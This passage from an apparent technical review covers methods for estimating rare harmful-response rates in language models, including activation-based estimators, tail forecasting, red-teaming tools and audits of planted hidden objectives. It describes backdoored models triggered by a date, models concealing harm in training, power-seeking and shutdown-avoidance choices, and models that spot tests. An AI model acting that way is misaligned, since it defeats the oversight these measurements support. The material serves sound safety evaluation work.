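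None of these methods produces an upper confidence bound. Suppose a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million always triggers the harmful output. A sample of 65,536 ordinary prompts has a 94% chance of missing that phrase. If it does, the fitted distribution will describe the model's activations without the trigger, and any probability it gives to the harmful region will come from the assumed shape of its tails. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

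### Why the Alignment Research Center still favours activations

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation methods even though importance sampling performed best in their comparison. One reason is that estimating a probability can be easy even when finding an example is infeasible. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular output. But if we treat the output as random, the probability of getting that particular output is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

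A language model could contain a similar obstacle. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never find the evidence of the date that triggers the harmful behavior, but analyzing the model's internals might reveal that some combination of activations would lead to harm.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the theory behind this hope. It considers a judge that labels an action catastrophic only if the action's internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If an evaluator could find the model feature responsible for each direction, and each feature was active on 1% of inputs, then assuming the features are independent would give a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability this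 small, but a few thousand inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

An estimate that was wrong by several orders of magnitude might still be useful for detecting deception. A model that deliberately hides harmful behaviour during training will probably misjudge its situation now and then. It would therefore cause catastrophes far more often than a benign model, which is very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. Validating a quantilizer's base distribution requires a more accurate estimate, because the operator has to compare the rate with a specific limit.

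Activation methods could also extend adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate is equivalent to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the failures the sampler finds. An activation-based estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found a failure. If it is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers could train the model to lower it directly. They would then need other evidence to validate the model, because training might lower the estimate by making the fitted distribution less accurate instead of making harm less likely.

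### Modelling a network layer by layer

Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the activations just before the output. The Alignment Research Center describes a more ambitious approach, which joins the model and the judge into one network and follows a probability distribution through it. The method starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn, for instance by a bell curve with the right averages and correlations. The last layer gives an estimate of the probability that the judge will report a catastrophe.

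The centre considers this approach fundamentally flawed for two reasons. The first is that it loses information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes it on along with x, and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but if the approximation can't represent the connection between x and h(x), it treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

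The second reason is that the distribution causes problems whether or not it allows combinations of activations that no input could produce. If it includes them, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. If it excludes them all, the estimate is exactly right for some distribution of inputs, so it can't reflect reasonable uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network fails on exactly one of N inputs and a 50% chance that it never fails, and nobody can feasibly work out which. A sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), but a method that allows only possible activations can't give a positive estimate unless it has found the failing input.

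Accurately calculating the probability that an arbitrary network gives a particular output is at least NP-hard, so researchers believe no efficient method works for every network. A good estimate may still be possible. For example, if a randomly chosen logical formula has 100 conditions, and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, then (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 in a million, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an input satisfies them all. This estimate could be far too low if someone chose the formula because many inputs satisfy it.

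Training chooses a network's parameters in much the same way, so treating them as random would give a terrible estimate. The centre argues that the training process has access to all the information that went into choosing them, and hopes that an estimator built up alongside the model during training could use it. When the centre published this theory, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

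### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* made this hope more precise in 2025. The simplest example again relies on independence. If a judge reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same computing time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. The algorithm must answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. A more practical version of the principle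 also requires that finding the explanation take no longer than training the network did, up to a constant factor.

The algorithm must reason from the network's structure and can't assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a rough analysis had given an estimate of 0 for the network's average output, but the algorithm then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and the network outputs 1 every time. Unless it can explain these outputs, the algorithm should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1. An incomplete explanation could therefore be worse than none for a safety argument, because it could lead to a tiny estimate for a common failure.

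Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare harms. If the true rate is 10⁻⁸ and the computing budget is 65,536 runs, sampling has a standard error of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. An algorithm that always answered zero would be wrong by only 10⁻⁸, so it would meet the accuracy requirement but provide no information. The centre expects an algorithm that matches sampling in every case to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit, but this is a further conjecture.

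The results so far concern systems much simpler than a trained language model. The centre reports algorithms that compete with sampling on problems such as estimating how often a random input satisfies a random logical formula. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 study by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues of wide networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. The method tracks the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations through the layers, and it can outperform sampling even for rare events. Trained language models have neither random parameters nor such simple inputs.

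### From one token to a whole response

Ranking a particular token first is a much simpler event than giving a harmful response. The final layer's parameters determine exactly which activations rank the token first, and a single run of the model is enough to check whether it happens. A 200-token response takes 200 runs, with a random choice after each, and whether it is harmful depends on the meaning of the whole text. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

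The two studies also differ in their source of randomness. Angell and colleagues measured how often a model's randomly sampled responses to a fixed request were harmful, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and made the model's choice deterministic for each one. A quantilizer's harm rate averages over both prompts and responses.

Wu and Hilton suggest reducing complex behaviour to a single token by having another model judge the response and end its answer with "yes" or "no". An evaluator could then sample a response to each of 65,536 realistic prompts, have the judge read each response, and apply quadratic logit decomposition to the judge's final activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that both activation methods would work unchanged on prompts whose tokens aren't independent. Neither study tested them on such prompts or on whole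 responses.

Assuming independence might bias the estimate in opposite directions for different base models. Suppose that part a of the judge's activations mainly reflected how dangerous the topic was, and part b how much practical detail the response gave. A model fine-tuned to refuse would seldom give details on dangerous topics, so recombination would pair dangerous topics with details from harmless answers and overestimate the harm rate. A pretrained model continues a dangerous document in the same manner, so danger and detail could occur together more often than they would by chance. Recombination would then underestimate the harm rate, and the quantilizer could exceed its limit.

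## Can failure rates seen in small tests be extrapolated?

Activation methods extrapolate from a model's internal states. An evaluator can also extrapolate from measured risks, either from a small set of prompts to a much larger one or from a less safe version of a model to the model itself. Both approaches assume that a trend continues beyond the measured range.

### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

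Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to use the query risks of 1,000 prompts to estimate how risky the riskiest of 100,000 will be. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, that shape must be a Fréchet, Weibull or Gumbel distribution. The Fréchet arises from heavy tails, the Weibull from values with a fixed upper limit, and the Gumbel mostly from tails that fall off exponentially or faster.

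Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assumed the Gumbel case. Query risks can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first converted each query risk p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no lower or upper limit. In the Gumbel case, the fraction S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly exponentially at high scores, so

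ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where the slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, which is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Undoing the conversion gives a power law for the query risk p(n) that one prompt in n exceeds:

−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a query risk above 10⁻¹⁰, and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 10⁻⁷. The exponent shrinks from 10 to 7, a factor of 0.7, so the line predicts an exponent of 4.9 for one prompt in 10,000 and 3.43 for one in 100,000. The forecast query risk for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is then about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. On that prompt, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause harm up to 3.7% of the time.

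The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the fit. A factor of 0.65 instead of 0.7 would give a forecast of 1.1 × 10⁻³, and a factor of 0.75 would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy. A language model's loss falls as a power law with the amount of training, and picking the riskiest of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimization. This is a reason to try the fit, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight. A distribution whose maximum approaches the Gumbel shape can still have a curved tail at realistic sample sizes. For a bell curve, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values puts the 1-in-100,000 value at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true figure is 4.3. If the tail is heavier than exponential, it curves the other way and the forecast is too low.

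### Anthropic's experiments

In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. For a baseline forecast, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the sample, not just the highest.

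In a second set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, choosing between an acceptable action and one that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for these tests covered 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application.

The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

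| Forecast | What stood for query risk | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, misuse | Probability of one fixed text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, misuse | Probability of one keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, misuse | Probability of one fixed text | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest risk, misuse | Share of sampled responses with a keyword | 0.17 | none |
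| Highest risk, misaligned choices | Probability of the answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choices | Probability of the answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line beat the bell curve in every comparison in the table, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, emphasizes that 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude in a nearly identical setting, from 1,000 prompts to 90,000. If the two settings behaved alike, the other 14% of forecasts were off by an average of at least 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 300.

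The forecasts of the highest misuse risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of the misuse tests measured "query risk" as the probability that the model would produce one prewritten sentence. Computing this takes only one run of the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The sentence's probability is one term in the sum that makes up the query risk, and a good forecast of that term doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the sum. For the share of prompts above a threshold, the researchers used the probability of a keyword given the beginning of the sentence.

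Only one misuse test sampled complete responses. The researchers drew 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error was a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the highest risk would stay at its level in the evaluation set. But 500 responses can't measure a nonzero risk below 0.2%, so this test provides little evidence about prompts with risks near 10⁻⁸. The multiple-choice tests used the exact probability of the answer, but a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

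### A forecast without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed text with estimates of the true query risk, which they obtained by importance sampling. Let F(τ) be the fraction of prompts with a query risk of at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that all of them stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is

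1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 prompts and finds two with a query risk above 1%. Then F(0.01) is about 0.998, and the chance that at least one of 500 new prompts exceeds 1% is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 63%.

Angell and colleagues took F from the measured prompts instead of fitting a line to the tail. This avoids any assumption about the tail's shape, but the forecast can't go beyond the highest measured risk. If none of the 1,000 prompts had a risk above 1%, F(0.01) would equal 1, and the forecast chance of meeting a prompt with a risk above 1% would be zero for any number of new prompts. Yet the 95% upper bound on the share of such prompts would be 0.3%, and at that share the chance of meeting at least one among 500 new prompts would be 78%.

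To test the forecast, the researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set, and found that results on the evaluation set reliably forecast those on the deployment set.

The paper doesn't mention keeping versions of the same request together. A purely random split would put an average of 7.5 versions of each request in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The chance that a particular request had no version in the evaluation set would be 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so the chance that all 309 requests appeared in both sets would be 96%. The test therefore measured how well the forecast works for new wordings of the same requests, which is probably easier than forecasting for new topics.

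New wordings are still a meaningful test because they can greatly change the risk. The request with an estimated query risk of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 had a reworded version with a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times as high. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test involved little extrapolation. The risk estimates for both sets also relied on importance sampling, so both the forecast and the outcome would omit any family of harmful responses that the sampler missed.

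### The worst prompt and the average

The cost bound uses the average query risk (the harm rate), while these forecasts mostly concern the highest query risk. To get the harm rate from a fitted tail, an evaluator has to add up the query risks at every level of rarity. The table shows this sum for the earlier example, in which the exponent is multiplied by 0.7 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The harm rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

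| Prompts, by rank in query risk | Query risk | Share of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the riskiest 1 in 1,000 | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.4% | 34% |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 0.4% to 2.1% | 26% |
| Riskiest 1 in 10 million | above 2.1% | 14% |

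Almost all of the harm rate comes from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts. An evaluator who simply averaged the query risks of 1,000 prompts would typically get a few times 10⁻¹⁰, about 100 times too low. Even a perfect forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would miss the three-quarters of the harm rate that comes from rarer prompts. To capture 86% of the harm rate, the extrapolated line would have to stay accurate up to 10,000 times the size of the evaluation set.

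Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, which is closer to the quantity needed for the cost bound. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model responds once to each of n prompts. For independent prompts with a harm rate of r, this chance averages 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so a forecast of it can be converted into a harm rate. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20, even with a fixed text in place of the true query risk.

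OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the conversion by measuring average rates directly. Williams and colleagues found that it gave better forecasts than another kind of extrapolation, which used earlier models to relate failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts to rates in real traffic.

The riskiest prompt matters when an operator needs a limit for every prompt or every step of a task. If no prompt had a query risk above 10⁻⁸, the harm rate would be at most 10⁻⁸. But a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts doesn't give such a limit, because the next prompt could be riskier.

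### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A 2026 forum post by Pernice and Aranguri, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolates between models instead of between prompts. A rollout is one sampled response. The method estimates the query risk of a single prompt using a less safe version of the model that often gives harmful responses.

At every token, a program averages the scores from the original model and the less safe version, with weights α and 1 − α, and samples from the result. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the harmful response rate was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was below 50%. The evaluator can therefore measure the rate at values of α where harmful responses are common, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1, which corresponds to the original model.

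Suppose 40% of responses are harmful at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.6. If each further step of 0.1 also divides the rate by ten, the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the second measurement had been 2%, each step would divide the rate by 20, and the forecast would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is 32 times lower. With 100 responses per measurement, the difference between two and four harmful ones could easily be chance. Fitting more points reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

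The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a copy without the activation direction associated with refusal. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and kept those that the model refused all 100 times. They then checked how well the method could identify which of these requests the model answered harmfully at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

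The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts. The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group would get a higher estimate than one from the second. This measure would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low, but a safety argument relying on the estimates would fail. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampler drew from the less safe copy without the tuning Angell and colleagues used to bring a proposal closer to its target.

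Pernice and Aranguri caution that the method requires a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the observed straight-line relation might not hold in other settings.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the accuracy of the estimated rates. Their method compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety fine-tuning and reverses the change, which it can do several times over, until failures are common enough to count. In their main example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret values, and it fails if the code's running time could reveal information about them.

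ALE needs only one batch of judged responses, because it calculates the slope of the line from the failures in that batch. Let P(α) be the total probability of all failing responses, where α now measures how far the program has moved back from the fine-tuned model. The slope of ln P(α) equals the average, over failing responses, of the slope of each response's log probability. The program can compute these slopes from the token probabilities of both models. If 12% of responses fail and the average slope is 1.8, moving 5.5 units towards the fine-tuned model multiplies the rate by e^(−9.9), giving an estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

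Across 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of rates from direct sampling. With about 1,000 judged responses, the method could estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵. These estimates are much better evidence than a ranking, but 10⁻⁵ is still 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ that a quantilizer might require. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that a straight line for individual tokens doesn't in general imply a straight line for whole responses, and that the line bends as the failure rate approaches 100%.

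### A rare cause that the trend doesn't show

All of these forecasts can fail if harm has a second, rarer cause. If one prompt in 20,000 contains an unusual phrase that raises the query risk to 50%, there is a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts used in the earlier forecast contains it. In that case, the ten highest scores are the same as they would have been without the phrase, so the fitted line is also the same and fits just as well.

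| | Forecast from the line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk among 100,000 prompts | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | at least 50%, almost certainly |
| Harm rate | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 2.8 in a million | 0.25% |

The harm rate is about 900 times the forecast. Jones and colleagues argue that extending their forecasts to billions of prompts would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They are right about the distance on the plot, but each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also adds kinds of prompts that were too rare to appear before.

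The same problem can affect extrapolation between models. In the earlier example, the forecast for the original model was 4 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the model also gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times because it fails to recognize the request as harmful, and removing its tendency to refuse doesn't change this. At α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, this second cause adds 0.01% to rates of 40% and 4%, which is too little to notice. At α = 1, it accounts for almost all of the harm, and the true rate is 26 times the forecast. When the rates from several causes each follow their own straight line, the one that declines most slowly accounts for most of the harm at the safe end, so a line fitted at the unsafe end underestimates the rate there.

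In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found underestimates of this kind on real prompts. They measured the probability that a model's response to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050.

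Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts, one of which is sampling noise. This noise usually makes a line through the ten highest scores slightly too steep and the forecast too high, which could help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the tail can cause errors in either direction, and a rare kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set causes underestimates. A record of overestimates on one set of prompts therefore provides no margin of safety against kinds of prompt missing from that set.

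If risks on common prompts carry little information about risks on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its tail follows the line more closely. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. But the original set has to include the rare kind of prompt, or the training has no error to correct.

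## What does automated red-teaming say about a harm rate?

A trend fitted to a sample can't reveal a kind of prompt that the sample doesn't contain. Automated red-teaming searches for such prompts and can find failures that millions of random samples would miss. But its success rate isn't a harm rate, and converting its findings into a probability requires extra information.

### Generator, target and judge

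In the usual design, a generator writes test prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge labels the answers. The generator then uses the labels to write prompts that draw harmful answers more often. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. The generator was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The target was a chatbot made by giving Gopher a different prompt, and the judge was a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognize offensive replies.

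At first, the generator continued a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million such questions. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for questions that led to offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%. The most successful generator produced questions on a single theme, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". A stronger penalty for departing from the original generator kept the questions more varied but made them less successful.

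The chatbot never changed, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the questions. The 3.7% figure is the harm rate for questions the untrained generator writes, with repeated questions counted once. Half a million samples make that figure very precise, but it doesn't measure the harm rate for questions real users ask. Perez and colleagues likewise treat a search that finds no failures as evidence only about the distribution they tested.

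*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent tool, which Anthropic released as open source. An evaluator describes a behaviour, and AI agents devise scenarios that might bring it out. An agent then plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

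Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour. Even if all 300 conversations had been clean, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate would have been 1%, and it would have applied only to Bloom's own scenarios. The results also depend on the agent. In one test, the measured difference between a model with a planted habit and an ordinary one was about six points with most agents, but only one point with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues advise always reporting Bloom's results with the configuration that produced them. They also acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common the behaviours really are.

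### What an attack success rate leaves out

Suppose a search finds a kind of prompt that leads to a harmful response 40% of the time. If these prompts make up a share s of the prompt distribution, they add 0.4 × s to the harm rate. The table shows two possibilities, assuming that no other prompts lead to harmful responses.

| Share of prompts of this kind | Harm rate | Limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
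|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 10⁻³ | 10% |
| 1 in 400 million | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

If the operator needs a harm rate of at most 10⁻⁸, the model exceeds that limit by a factor of 100,000 in one case and meets it in the other. The search gives 40% in both cases because it selects prompts for their success and doesn't measure s. An operator with records of real traffic could estimate s by counting prompts of this kind, without generating any responses. However, 0.4 × s would still cover only the kind of prompt the search had found.

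A success rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries each request. If a study counts a request as a success when any of 1,000 attempts works, a query risk of 0.1% on every request gives a success rate of 63%.

### When a search gives a probability

An evaluator can correct for the search by reweighting its results, as in importance sampling. If the generator writes prompt x with probability P(x), and x has probability D(x) in the prompt distribution, the evaluator weights each harmful result by D(x)/P(x).

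The generators that Perez and colleagues used come close to allowing this. Both the untrained and the trained generator are language models, so a program can compute the probability that each would write a given question. The trained generator could then help measure a much rarer failure among the untrained generator's questions. However, the researchers drew each token only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. The trained generator therefore can't produce some questions that the untrained one can, and reweighting would omit any harm they cause.

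With real users, the main obstacle is D(x), because nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a particular message. P(x) can also be a problem, because the probability of a message from Bloom is a sum over every scenario and train of thought that could have led the agent to it. RARETRAP, the splitting method of Eshra and colleagues, avoids both problems by defining an artificial prompt distribution and recording the conditional probability at each step.

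The other approach is to fix the prompt, search for harmful responses, and add up their probabilities under the target model. The evaluator then doesn't need to know how likely the search was to find each response.

### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues' tree search takes this approach. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰ possible 128-token responses, so the program has to select which branches to explore.

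It starts with 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses to the prompt and finds the difference between their average activations. It then scores each partial response by multiplying its probability by a measure of how well its activations match this difference, with a bonus for short responses so that the search doesn't drop them too early. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring partial response and extends it separately with each of the K most likely next tokens. It uses half its budget this way and the rest to complete promising responses with the most likely token at each step.

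Adding the probability of a harmful partial response to the total counts every possible continuation of it as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues assume that later text can't make a harmful response harmless. Without this assumption, the total isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the harm rate.

The table gives more results from Llama 3.2 3B for the earlier request about an explosive. Each result is for a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, with K = 10.

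| Temperature | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

The result at temperature 1 rules out a query risk of 10⁻⁸ or less. This holds when the model samples only from its ten most likely tokens at each step, as in the experiment, and the judge checks only for listed words. The upper bounds barely change with temperature because they depend almost entirely on the number of responses sampled.

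A lower bound can also be far below the true risk. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, the judge labelled 8.6% of the directly sampled responses harmful at temperature 1. The tree search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁹, about 20 million times lower. Harmful responses can have so many wordings that a search with a small budget finds only a tiny fraction of their total probability. Direct sampling gave a much better lower bound here, since the lower end of its usual 95% interval was 2.4%.

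The settings can matter just as much. For the request about an explosive, raising K from 10 to 20 increased the larger model's lower bound from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Part of this increase may be real, because K = 20 allows responses that K = 10 excludes. Still, an evaluator who tried only K = 10 might have thought the model was extremely safe.

Using activations to guide the search doesn't always help. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of the activation-guided search and compared it with Beaver, which always explores the most probable unfinished response. In 200 tests with equal budgets, Beaver proved that the query risk was above 10% in 92 cases, and the activation-guided search did so in 51. Exploring the most probable responses first suits harms this common, so the comparison provides little evidence about harms with probabilities near 10⁻⁸.

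### Subtracting harmless branches

The same kind of tree can give an upper bound. The probabilities of all the responses to a prompt add up to 1, so the query risk is at most 1 minus the total probability of the responses that the judge has confirmed to be harmless. Unlike the bound from a clean sample, this one has no 5% chance of error.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a toy model that answers a request to list some files by writing a short computer command. After eight runs of the model, Beaver has confirmed that responses with a total probability of 58% are harmless and that one with a probability of 9% is harmful. The other 33% is unresolved, so the query risk is between 9% and 42%.

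Harmless responses are harder to count than harmful ones. The program can count a whole branch as soon as it becomes irreversibly harmful, but a harmless beginning can still lead to a harmful ending, so the program has to confirm harmless responses one at a time. Suppose a model writes 32 tokens and chooses between two equally likely options for each, which gives about 4.3 billion equally likely responses. To show that the harm rate is at most 10⁻⁸, the program has to confirm that all but 42 of them are harmless.

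Refusals have the same problem, because a model can phrase them in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 301 cases in which a reasoning model had decided to refuse a request that invited a toxic reply. Beaver could prove for only one of them that the risk of a toxic answer was at most 10%.

More computation narrows the gap slowly. In tests where Qwen3-4B wrote up to 32 tokens of code, 25% of the probability was still unresolved on average after about 1,160 runs of the model per prompt, and 15% after about 6,100. If each further fivefold increase in runs reduced the unresolved share by about 40%, reaching 10⁻⁸ would take more than 10²⁶ runs per prompt.

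Restricting the model's choices makes the bounds much tighter. In the coding tests, when the model sampled only from the most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, the unresolved share fell to about 1% after 305 runs. This is still a million times as large as 10⁻⁸, and the restriction leaves a quantilizer fewer responses to choose from.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is strong evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a failure that was there. Researchers can estimate this probability by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether investigators who don't know about it can find it.

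In 2025, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model by training it to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use for fine-tuning. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. That gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of 19% to 99%, and it applies to only one objective. The teams' methods included analysing training data and the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how well a search using prompts alone would have done.

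Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, including secret political loyalties and excessive deference to users, and trained the models not to admit to them. They also built an AI agent to investigate the models with various tools. *AuditBench* reports that the tools' effectiveness differed between tests of the tools alone and tests in which the agent used them, so an evaluator needs to test the complete search system.

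Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would leave considerable doubt about a search's detection rate. If the search found all 14 behaviours, and they were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, the 95% lower confidence bound on that rate would be 81%. The 56 models are not 56 independent tests, because several models share each behaviour.

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure an operator depends on its detection rate and the operator's initial suspicion. Suppose the operator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a failure serious enough to break the harm limit. If a search with a 75% detection rate finds nothing, that probability falls to 20%. With a detection rate of 5%, it falls only to 49%. If repeated searches have the same blind spots, they lower the probability less than independent searches would.

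Planted behaviours may also be much easier to find than the failures that matter for a quantilizer. Bloom distinguished models with planted quirks from ordinary ones in nine of ten tests. (In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to.) But Bloom was given a description of each quirk and needed only 50 conversations per model, so the quirks must have been common in its scenarios. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company.

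Neither result shows how often a search would find a failure that affects one prompt in ten million. To measure this, researchers could plant failures that occur at different known frequencies, down to the operator's limit, and see how the detection rate changes.

A model might also behave well because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a more open-ended search tool, which found deception and attempts to undermine oversight in tests of 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to notice they were being tested. If planted-behaviour tests use only models that don't react to being tested, they will overestimate the chance of finding harm in a model that does.

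### Refuting a claim and improving an estimate

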